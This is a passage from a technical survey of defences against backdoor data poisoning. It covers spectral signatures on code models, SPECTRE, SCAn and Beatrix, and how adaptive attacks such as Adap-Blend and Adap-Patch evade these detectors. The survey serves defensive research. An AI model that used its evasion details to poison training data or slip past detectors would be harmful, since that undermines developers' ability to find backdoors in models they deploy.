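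Even so, developers often adapt existing networks in this way because it takes little data and computation. The result is good evidence that spectral signatures can fail completely in that setting, but weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

### Adapting the method to computer code

Models that read computer code learn mostly from public repositories, which outsiders can contribute to. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) adapted spectral signatures to models that read a function and predict its name. Their triggers were pieces of code that never run, such as an instruction to print a message if a random number between 0 and 1 is below zero. Some attacks always inserted the same code, while others inserted code generated at random from a set of rules.

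They scored each example by its projection onto the top ten singular vectors together, instead of only the first, because a varied trigger may affect the representation in several ways. They also had to choose which of the model's internal vectors to use as the representation, and this choice greatly affected the detection rate. For one model, with 5% of the training set poisoned and a fixed trigger, the detection rate was 17.6% using the encoder's output, which is an average over the whole function, and 96.9% using the vectors that the model computes while choosing each word of its answer.

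In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) noticed that later researchers kept reusing these settings and concluding that the method worked poorly on code. They tested 28 combinations of settings on models that write a one-sentence summary of a Python function, varying the number of singular vectors (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). Each poisoned function was paired with a summary stating that the function loads safely from disk. They used fixed triggers, randomly generated triggers, and adaptive triggers, which rename parts of the code to suit each function.

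Before any defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. The table gives the attack success rate after removal and retraining, with poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Randomly generated | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomly generated | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
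| Randomly generated | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Tuning made a large difference in several cases, and Le and colleagues are right that a poor result with the usual settings doesn't show that the method can't work. But they found the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the attacker's trigger, which a defender doesn't have. No combination of settings was best against every attack.

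The most useful finding is that using more singular vectors helped greatly at a poisoning rate of 1%. The average attack success rate after removal was 97.8% with one to three vectors and 10.8% with ten or more. The lemma's added term would suggest this, since a small amount of poison adds little variance and the direction that leads to it may rank well below the first. Le and colleagues recommend fewer vectors at higher rates, but the advantage was 6.4 percentage points at 5% and 1.5 points at 10%, both well within the margins of error.

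The defender again has to know roughly how much poison there is to use this pattern. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's test score with published results, since heavy poisoning raised the score when the test set was poisoned too. This comparison would not help a defender whose test data are clean, because scores on clean data changed by less than 10%.

They also found that the detection rate is a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. Across all settings, its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and at poisoning rates of 5% and 10% it was close to zero. The share of the remaining data that is clean had a much higher correlation, 0.76. A detector that catches 90% of the poison in a set of 10,000 examples leaves 10 poisoned examples if the original rate was 1%, but 100 if it was 10%. Both measures require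 knowing which examples are poisoned, so a defender facing a real attack cannot calculate them.

Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of its training data poisoned. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for randomly generated triggers and from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive ones. The rate stayed at 100% for fixed triggers. Every figure is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that the test used very few examples.

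## SPECTRE: estimating what clean data looks like before searching

Spectral signatures fail when natural variation within a class, such as in lighting or distance to the camera, is greater than the variation caused by the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happened under most of the attacks they tried, because the poison often lay in directions along which clean examples vary little. Their detector estimates how the clean examples vary, then rescales the representations so that this variation is equal in every direction. After this rescaling, called whitening, even a small poisoned group can dominate the direction of greatest variance.

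### A poisoned group that plain spectral scoring misses

Suppose each representation has only two numbers and a class contains 5,000 clean images. Across these images, both numbers average zero. The first reflects how close the camera was and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker adds 500 images whose representations are all (0, 6).

Across the whole class, the first number now has a variance of about 91 and the second about 3.9, so the top singular vector lies along the first number. That number is zero for every poisoned image, so the poisoned images get the lowest possible score. A defender who removes the 750 highest-scoring images removes only clean ones, which raises the poisoned share of the class from 9.1% to 10.5%.

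To whiten the data, the defender divides each number by its standard deviation among the clean images. (If the numbers are correlated, the defender instead subtracts the clean mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the clean covariance matrix.) The clean images now have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the poison is still at (0, 6). The top singular vector now points directly at the poison, and the 750 highest-scoring images include all 500 poisoned ones. The lemma of Tran and colleagues would require the two groups to be about 81 units apart before whitening and about 8 afterwards, but a smaller distance is enough here, as it was in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

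However, the defender doesn't know which images are clean. Dividing by the standard deviations of the whole class instead, about 9.5 and 2.0, would give both numbers a variance of exactly 1. The data would then be equally spread in every direction, so the search would have no basis for choosing one. A direction picked at random might still point roughly towards the poison in two dimensions, but with hundreds of dimensions it would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to it.

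Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, use a many-dimensional version of this construction to argue that the method needs both whitening and a robust estimate of the clean covariance. (In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data.) They also prove a guarantee for SPECTRE, assuming that the clean and poisoned representations each follow a normal distribution and that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. If ε is the poisoned share, the distance between the two centres after whitening must be at least

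c·√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

where c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified and ξ, which is below 1, limits the poison's variance relative to the clean data's. With enough examples, filtering then reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times a power of ε, such as ε³.

When ε falls from 10% to 1%, this distance grows by a factor of at most 1.4, while the distance in the earlier lemma grows by a factor of 3.2. This is a good theoretical reason to expect SPECTRE to work better against small attacks, though the theorem doesn't give an actual distance because its constant is unknown.

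### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

SPECTRE's estimator is an existing algorithm from robust statistics, designed for normally distributed data. It looks for a quadratic function of the data, such as the square of the second number in the example, that varies more than it would if all the data were normally distributed. It discards the data points that cause the excess variation and repeats until it finds no such function. The defender has to give the algorithm an estimate of the share of the data that is poisoned.

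The algorithm's guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of values in a representation and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, d was 4,096, so with 10% poison d²/ε² is about 1.7 billion. Each class had about 5,000 images.

Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the representations onto the top k singular vectors of the class. This greatly reduces the figure, but it is still 40,000 at k = 20, and some of their attacks needed a much larger k. Unless the constant omitted from the formula is small, the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, and the evidence for SPECTRE is mainly its experimental results.

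### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the defender gives each example a quantum entropy (QUE) score:

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1) ).

Here h̃ᵢ is the whitened representation of example i, and Σ̃ is the average of h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ over the whole class, including the poison. Σ̃ would equal the identity matrix I if the class were clean and the estimates were perfect. ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The name refers to the quantum-entropy term in a maximisation problem that Q/Tr(Q) solves, not to any quantum property of the data.

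The score is a weighted average of an example's squared distances from the clean centre along each principal direction. A direction with variance λ has weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)), where λ_max is the largest variance. With α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues use throughout, the weight is about 55 for the direction of greatest variance and 1 for a direction with the normal variance of 1. In the two-dimensional example, each poisoned image scores about 35 and the average clean image scores 1.

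The parameter α sets how strongly the score favours the top directions. At α = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length of the whitened representation divided by k. As α approaches infinity, only the top direction counts, which is equivalent to plain spectral scoring on whitened data. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal for several values of α.

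| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisoned images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using only the top direction failed badly in the first row. The 500 poisoned images there varied widely, and the top direction was 35.7° from the line between the clean and poisoned centres. The third row had so little poison that only the top direction carried a useful signal, and weighting all directions equally diluted it.

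### Choosing k and the target class

If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data have many extreme values, which distort the robust estimate. For one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, k had to be at most 55, while for a two-pixel attack with 31 images, it had to be at least 85.

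The defender can't measure the detection rate, so Hayase and colleagues choose k by the average QUE score instead. For each k, they run the detector, remove the suspicious examples, whiten the whole class with the covariance of the remaining ones and compute the average score. They then choose the k with the highest average. If the removed examples include the poisoned ones, the remaining examples give a good estimate of clean variation and the removed ones score very high, which raises the average.

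Across the attacks tested, this rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing the best k in hindsight raised these figures to 98.6% and 90.3%. A fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% on average but only 4.0% in the worst case.

The defender finds the target class in the same way, by computing the highest average score for each label and choosing the label with the largest value. This identified the right class for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. It also discards less clean data, because the defender removes images from one class instead of all ten.

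But the rule always selects exactly one class, even when the training set is clean, and if there are two target classes, it misses one. Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE therefore can't certify that a training set is clean.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues added pictures of trucks labelled as deer to CIFAR-10. The triggers were either coloured pixels or faint waves across the whole image. To weaken the spectral signature, some attacks split the trigger so that each poisoned training image contained only one of two or three pixels, or one of two waves. The test images contained all the pixels or both waves.

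The last four columns of the table give attack success rates, first without any defence and then after removal and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed by SPECTRE | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 249 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 124 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
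| Three pixels | 500 | 490 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 245 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 123 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 500 | 493 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| One wave | 250 | 248 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| One wave | 125 | 124 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Two waves | 500 | 493 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
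| Two waves | 250 | 248 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Two waves | 125 | 124 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE removed the backdoor every time, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 93%. It also found all the poisoned images in nine clean-label attacks, each of which used 62, 125 or 250 of them. Spectral signatures found every poisoned image in two of those nine attacks and almost none in five.

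The gap between SPECTRE and the other methods is large enough that the details of the comparison hardly affect the conclusion, but the individual figures are less reliable because each comes from a single retraining. For example, with a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after the spectral defence. Much of that rise is probably chance, because removing about 190 clean images would have raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

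The clustering column also differs somewhat from the method of Chen and colleagues. Hayase and colleagues told the defender which cluster to search, which helps, but then removed a fixed number of images from it at random, which can leave poisoned images behind.

Spectral signatures also did worse here than in the original paper, where every run with 250 poisoned images left at most 57 of them in the training set. Hayase and colleagues followed that paper's set-up and reused one of its trigger pixels. The difference may come from the pair of classes or from the layer the representations were taken from. The choice of layer mattered greatly in the tests on computer code.

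SPECTRE tested whether every step was needed by also running the detector without whitening and with whitening based on the class's ordinary covariance. With a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, the detector found none without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust estimate. With a two-wave trigger and 125 poisoned images, the counts were 0, 0 and 124. These results agree with the theoretical argument, except that ordinary whitening often helped somewhat instead of failing completely. Against some of the clean-label attacks, all three versions found every poisoned image.

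Hayase and colleagues state that SPECTRE completely removes backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. That describes their experiments fairly, but the defender in those experiments knew how many images were poisoned. The defender usually removed 1.5 times that number, and removing more or fewer made little difference as long as the total was at least the number poisoned. Splitting the trigger was a way to evade spectral signatures, not SPECTRE, and SPECTRE did less well in later tests with adaptive attacks.

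Missing a small amount of poison also matters more when a model is trained continuously. Wang and colleagues simulated federated learning in which the defender filters out suspicious participants in each round, based on the average representation of each participant's images. On CIFAR-10, with 15% of participants malicious, SPECTRE alone left an attack success rate of 75.8%, because the few malicious participants it missed in each round gradually taught the model the backdoor. Combining SPECTRE with a second model, which they retrained periodically and stopped training early, reduced the rate to 1.4%. Because the filter used averages rather than individual images, this is weaker evidence about searching an ordinary training set, but missed poison can build up in a similar way when a developer keeps adding data to the same model.

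### SCAn: borrowing the normal variation from other classes

SPECTRE has to estimate clean variation from the class that may contain the poison. SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), a detector introduced in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), instead estimates it from a small clean reference set covering all classes.

SCAn treats each representation as the sum of two parts, r = μ + e. The identity μ is the same for every example in a class, and the variation e follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, μ would represent the person, and e the pose, expression and lighting. The assumption that all classes share one distribution of variation is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less obviously true for datasets like CIFAR-10, where ships and frogs vary in different ways.

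A poisoned class has two identities, one for the clean examples and one for the poisoned ones. SCAn splits each class into the two groups that best fit this description, both with the shared covariance S, and compares the fit with that of a single group. The test statistic is

J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over all the examples in the class, μ is the centre of the class and μⱼ is the centre of the group to which SCAn has assigned the example. J measures how much closer the examples are to their own group's centre than to the centre of the class, in units of normal variation.

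In the two-dimensional example, separating the 500 poisoned images from the 5,000 clean ones gives J ≈ 16,400. But a large J alone doesn't show that a class is poisoned, because two groups fit any class better than one. Splitting 5,000 normally distributed clean images down the middle gives about 3,200. SCAn therefore adjusts J for the number of parameters and compares the result with the median over all classes. It flags a class whose distance from the median is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the typical distance, after a standard correction. SCAn needs a reasonable amount of poison, since with only 50 poisoned images the correct split would give about 1,800, less than the 3,200 from clean data.

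Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for an attack that mixes poisoned and clean representations. The attacker puts the trigger on stop signs and relabels them as speed limits, as usual, but also adds cover images, which are other signs that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the features of a stop sign, so the poisoned representations end up closer to the clean ones.

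On a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, they trained 1,376 networks with this attack. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the poisoned classes and measured the percentage of clean classes, rather than individual examples, that it flagged. Activation clustering flagged 77.5% and SCAn flagged 0.15%. Against ordinary attacks without cover images, neither flagged any clean classes.

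The clean reference set could be as small as 0.3% of the dataset, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the reference images were poisoned. It began to miss target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class, because poisoned classes then distort the comparison with the median. A larger reference set fixed this as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets.

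Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn by repeatedly adjusting the trigger and retraining. After 10,000 attempts over a month, J had not fallen meaningfully. One failed search for a better trigger is fairly weak evidence of robustness, since an attacker can also change which images carry the trigger and how they are labelled.

### Beatrix: how activations occur together

SPECTRE's theory and SCAn's test both assume that features are normally distributed. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, tested this assumption on a network with a backdoor and found that about 60% of the features were not. They were studying dynamic attacks, which use a different trigger for each image, and argue that the average representation of the poisoned images reveals much less in these attacks than when all images share one trigger.

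Their detector, Beatrix, compares Gram matrices. A layer of an image network has many channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. The Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels, calculated by multiplying their values at each position and adding the products. If both channels have the values (1, 0), the entry is 1. If the second channel has the values (0, 1) instead, the entry is 0, even though each channel's average activity is the same as before. A trigger that changes which patterns occur together therefore changes the matrix, even if average activity stays the same.

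Beatrix also computes higher-order versions by raising every value to a power p before multiplication and taking the p-th root of the result, which gives strong activations more weight. Orders up to four were enough in the experiments.

For each entry, the defender computes the median over a set of clean images of the same class and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. An entry within ten such deviations of the median counts as normal and scores zero. Any other entry's score is its distance beyond the limit, divided by the limit. The image's score is the average of its entries' scores, and the defender sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of clean images fall below it.

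This took 30 clean images per class, and Beatrix still identified the target class when five of the 30 were poisoned. Ma and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.1% against dynamic attacks, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. They designed Beatrix to screen inputs to a finished model, so these results don't directly show how well it would search a training set, although Beatrix can also score training images.

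The criticism that clean data may not be normally distributed applies more to SPECTRE's theoretical guarantees than to its use in practice. SPECTRE's choice of k already tends to exclude the directions that fit this assumption worst, and its score rises when poisoned examples are unusually spread out, not only when their average differs from that of clean examples.

### Distilled datasets

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a small set of synthetic images that can train a network to similar accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes DOORPING, an attack in which whoever carries out the distillation plants a backdoor in the synthetic images.

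The tests gave SPECTRE an advantage by applying it only to the target class. It separated the poisoned images well in some cases, including one using SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, but could not separate them on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another collection of object photographs, its accuracy was never above 50%. SCAn did not reliably identify the target class.

This is likely because distilled sets contain very few images per class, while estimating a covariance matrix requires many. The images are also synthetic, so they may vary differently from the photographs both detectors were designed for.

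## Four detectors retested against attackers who know them

SPECTRE and SCAn scored almost perfectly in their original papers, but apart from Tang and colleagues' attempts to evade their own detector, SCAn, the attacks in those papers were not designed to defeat either one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) built two attacks aimed at latent separability, the assumption behind activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE, and tested all four detectors against them in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They first released the work in May 2022 as *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

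Until then, most attacks that hid poisoned images in a network's representation required control over training, which an attacker who only contributes data doesn't have. The cover-image attack of Tang and colleagues requires control over only the data. But when Qi and colleagues used the attack on a network trained with random flips and crops, as developers commonly do, the poisoned images still formed a visible group. It was therefore unclear whether poisoned data alone could defeat the whole family of detectors.

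Both new attacks weaken the shared trace that a trigger leaves in the representations of poisoned images, so these representations lie closer to those of clean images.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The main test used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small image network whose representation contains only 64 numbers. Each attack put 150 poisoned images in the target class, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the class, compared with 10% or more in most of the original tests of activation clustering. Qi and colleagues compared their two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, with six earlier ones, and averaged three repeats of every experiment.

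Qi and colleagues gave the detectors some advantages. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE were given the number of poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed 1.5 times that number, or 225 images, from every class, while SPECTRE removed 225 from only the class it scored as most suspicious. Random flips and crops can change a detector's results considerably, and a defender can't know in advance whether to use them, so Qi and colleagues ran each detector with and without them and reported the better result.

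The first four columns of figures are detection rates. The last two are attack success rates, first without defence and then after SPECTRE and retraining.

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | No defence | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
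| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 7.7% |
| Different, invisible trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| Clean-label (CL) | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| Cover images (TaCT) | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 76.5% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

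SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from every earlier attack but almost none from the two adaptive attacks. Nearly all of the 225 images it discarded in the adaptive runs were clean, and the backdoors worked almost as well after retraining.

Two control experiments make it likely that the adaptation caused this. When Qi and colleagues used the same triggers in non-adaptive attacks, SPECTRE found 96.4% and 94.7% of the poison. It still found 84.0% of the poison from the Blend attack when there were only 50 poisoned images, so using few images wasn't enough to hide them.

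### What the older detectors already missed

Activation clustering found all of the poison from the patch attack but no more than a third from any other attack. Its failures against the adaptive attacks are therefore weak evidence about the effect of adaptation. Qi and colleagues used only the size test, with a limit of 35% of the class, and not the retraining test that Chen and colleagues recommended. Against Blend and ISSBA, the size test discarded no images, so neither half of any class can have fallen below the limit. With so little poison, k-means probably split the target class along some natural division.

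Some of the averages probably combine complete successes with complete failures. Activation clustering's 33.3% against the clean-label attack is what one complete success and two complete failures would average. The attack success rate after retraining fits this explanation, since it was 62.2%, about two-thirds of the original 93.6%. If so, a developer who searches a training set once would either succeed or fail completely.

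When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, activation clustering's detection rate against Blend rose from 0% to 85.3%, and SCAn's rose from 0% to 94.7%. Activation clustering still detected nothing against ISSBA. It can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned, as it did against Tamang's non-adaptive attack, which poisoned half of the target class.

Spectral signatures did better than clustering but still missed more than a third of the poison from three of the six earlier attacks. Removing 63.5% of the poisoned ISSBA images cut that attack's success rate to 1.1%, but the Dynamic attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time after 87.8% of its poisoned images were removed.

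On an unpoisoned training set, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images, or 750 from every class. SPECTRE discarded 750 images from only one class, or 1.5% of the set. Accuracy after retraining was 90.9% with spectral signatures and 91.6% with SPECTRE, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on the full set. Activation clustering and SCAn correctly removed nothing, but activation clustering also removed nothing in several runs on poisoned training sets.

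### Did SPECTRE search the wrong class?

SPECTRE detected 0% of the poisoned images in the Adap-Patch attack, which is worse than chance. Removing 225 images at random from the target class would have caught about seven of the 150 poisoned ones. A score of zero across three runs suggests that SPECTRE usually picked the wrong class, where it could not have found any poison however well it ranked the images. The published detection rates don't distinguish this error from a bad ranking.

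Tests with other networks support this. With VGG-16, whose representation has 512 numbers, spectral signatures found 59.3% of the Adap-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adap-Patch poison, while SPECTRE found none. The poisoned images must have stood out to some extent in that network, and spectral signatures can't choose the wrong class because they remove images from every class. With MobileNet-V2, spectral signatures found about 3% of each attack's poison and SPECTRE again found none.

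The results on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, make the case stronger:

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.7% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Blend | 84.8% | 70.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Dynamic | 75.9% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 0% |
| TaCT | 0% | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend | 0% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% | 74.4% | 35.6% | 0% |

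SPECTRE completely missed three of the four earlier attacks in these tests, so its zero detection rates against the adaptive attacks are not evidence that the adaptation worked. Spectral signatures found many more of the poisoned images, but also discarded between 17.8% and 25.4% of the clean ones.

Outside CIFAR-10, the contrast was clearest on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. SPECTRE detected all the poison from two non-adaptive attacks but none from two adaptive ones. Activation clustering and SCAn detected none from any of the four attacks.

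In a companion paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) let SPECTRE remove images from the more suspicious half of the classes. They also replaced ResNet-20, which has 270,000 adjustable weights, with ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. On CIFAR-10, with the same 0.3% of the set poisoned, SPECTRE now found 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison. After retraining, the attacks succeeded only 3.9% and 1.1% of the time, respectively. The false-positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 0.5% when SPECTRE searched a single class.

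This large reversal weakens any claim that the two attacks defeat SPECTRE in general. The experiment changed both the network and the number of classes, so it can't show how much each contributed. The network probably mattered, since a plot of the Adap-Blend representations shows a much clearer separation in ResNet-18 than in ResNet-20.

The other detectors gained less. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found 51.6% of the Adap-Blend poison, up from 13.3%, but only 1.1% of the Adap-Patch poison. Activation clustering and SCAn still found no poison from either attack. On traffic signs, SPECTRE found 98.3% of the poison from the Dynamic attack, all of which it had missed when it searched one class. It still found none from either adaptive attack.

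### What the attacks gave up

Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues increased the number of poisoned images to 1,000, or 2% of the training set. With that many examples, the network learns a strong response to the trigger despite the adaptation. Qi and colleagues conclude that the attacks stay hidden only with a moderate amount of poison.

Adap-Blend was also less effective than the non-adaptive attack with the same trigger, succeeding 76.5% of the time compared with 89.0%. With 50 poisoned images, its success rate was only 18.1%. It therefore worked well only within a limited range, with enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor but too few to expose it. Adap-Patch lost less effectiveness, succeeding 97.5% of the time with 150 poisoned images and 75.1% with 50.

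The poisoned and clean images also still differed in the representation. Qi and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how separate the two groups were. They relied on knowing which images were poisoned, information a defender wouldn't have. The scores were 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the earlier attacks. Using the same information, they then fitted the boundary that best separated the two groups. Clean and poisoned images still had different distributions of distance from this boundary, though the difference was much smaller than for non-adaptive attacks.

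Some trace of the poison therefore remained, but the four detectors lacked the information needed to find it. Attackers who control training can make poisoned and clean examples much harder to tell apart. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make them completely indistinguishable.

Some defences that don't search the training set still worked. One retrains the finished model, guided by a copy tuned on clean data. It reduced the attack success rate to 9.5% for Adap-Blend and 19.5% for Adap-Patch, although accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 81%. Another screens inputs while the model is in use, and caught 99.9% of the Adap-Patch inputs but only 7.4% of the Adap-Blend ones. Changing the Adap-Patch trigger to avoid this screening weakened the attack. The version that best evaded the screen had 5.3% of its inputs caught, but it succeeded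 only 25.6% of the time.

### What a counterexample can prove

One working attack that breaks latent separability is enough to show that defenders can't assume it. The two attacks did this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, keeping high success rates while all four detectors missed most of the poisoned samples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* draws the same limited conclusion and notes that detectors of this kind still work against a broad range of attacks.

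The result doesn't show that every detector must fail, because a detector may use a different signal, or the same signal in a network where it is stronger. The defender can also choose the network and how to train it after the attacker has committed to the poisoned data, an advantage that the four detectors mostly don't use. The companion paper calls this a "home field" advantage. It is smaller if the attacker can predict those choices, and Qi and colleagues' threat model assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm.

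Their new detector, confusion training, uses this advantage by training a network to fail on ordinary images. It mixes the suspect data with clean images that carry random wrong labels. These labels disrupt the link between an image's content and its label, but the network still learns to link the trigger to the target class. The detector then flags the training examples whose labels the network can still predict. Given 2,000 clean images, it found about 96% of the poisoned examples from each adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates of about 3%.

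Confusion training does not stop every attack either, and Qi and colleagues describe it as an empirical defence without a certified guarantee. Adap-Blend has since become a standard test case. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, several newer detectors found more than 90% of its poisoned samples on CIFAR-10. But Adap-Blend dates from 2022, so it does not count as an adaptive attack against a detector published years later.

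## Whether a planted pattern can be told from a natural one

Each detector described so far looks for a particular sign of poison, and an attacker who knows the sign can try to remove it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT argue that every detector has this weakness, because a trigger is one more feature of the data, like whiskers or grass, and nothing in the data alone marks it as planted. A detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and it can fail when that assumption is false.

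### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged because the pictures still showed cats. Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. Any large photo collection might contain a few cats in hats, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

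Khaddaj and colleagues also point to natural backdoors, which arise without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in a normally trained film-review classifier, where inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped its classification of 90% of the test reviews. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

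A detector that examines only the training files cannot always tell a planted pattern from a natural one. Suppose two developers hold identical photo collections, each with 100 photos of cats in hats. The photos are in one collection because owners like dressing up their cats, and in the other because an attacker added them. The detector must return the same result for both collections, so it is wrong about one of them, however much computing power it has.

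However, this argument applies only to triggers that could plausibly have occurred naturally. A picture of a stop sign that has a yellow square on it and is labelled as a speed limit is much harder to explain innocently. A defender who assumes that most labels match their pictures has a good reason to flag it, and can check that assumption by looking at a sample. Records of who supplied each picture could also distinguish the two cat collections, because they are evidence from outside the files. The argument therefore shows that detectors need assumptions, but not that detection is hopeless.

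An attacker can exploit a natural backdoor as easily as a planted one, so a developer would want to know about both. However, scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones in Tao and colleagues' models. The remedy depends on the pattern's origin. A developer can delete poisoned examples without losing anything the model needs, but deleting every picture of a tennis ball would leave the model unable to recognise one.

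### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Latent separability | It looks for a separate group of poisoned examples | Adaptive attacks mix poisoned and clean examples |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | It looks for patterns of that form | An attacker uses something else that attracts little notice, such as a hat |
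| Poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones | It looks for examples that do not help with the rest | Clean-label examples can help, because their labels are correct |
| Features that occur in many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | It trains a model that a few altered examples cannot sway | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

Only the last assumption leads to a guarantee against every attack up to a given size. One defence with such a guarantee divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each altered example can change only one model's vote, so a few altered examples cannot overturn a large majority. But each model learns from much less data, and a rare feature may appear in too few parts for enough models to learn it and decide the vote.

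### Looking for the strongest feature

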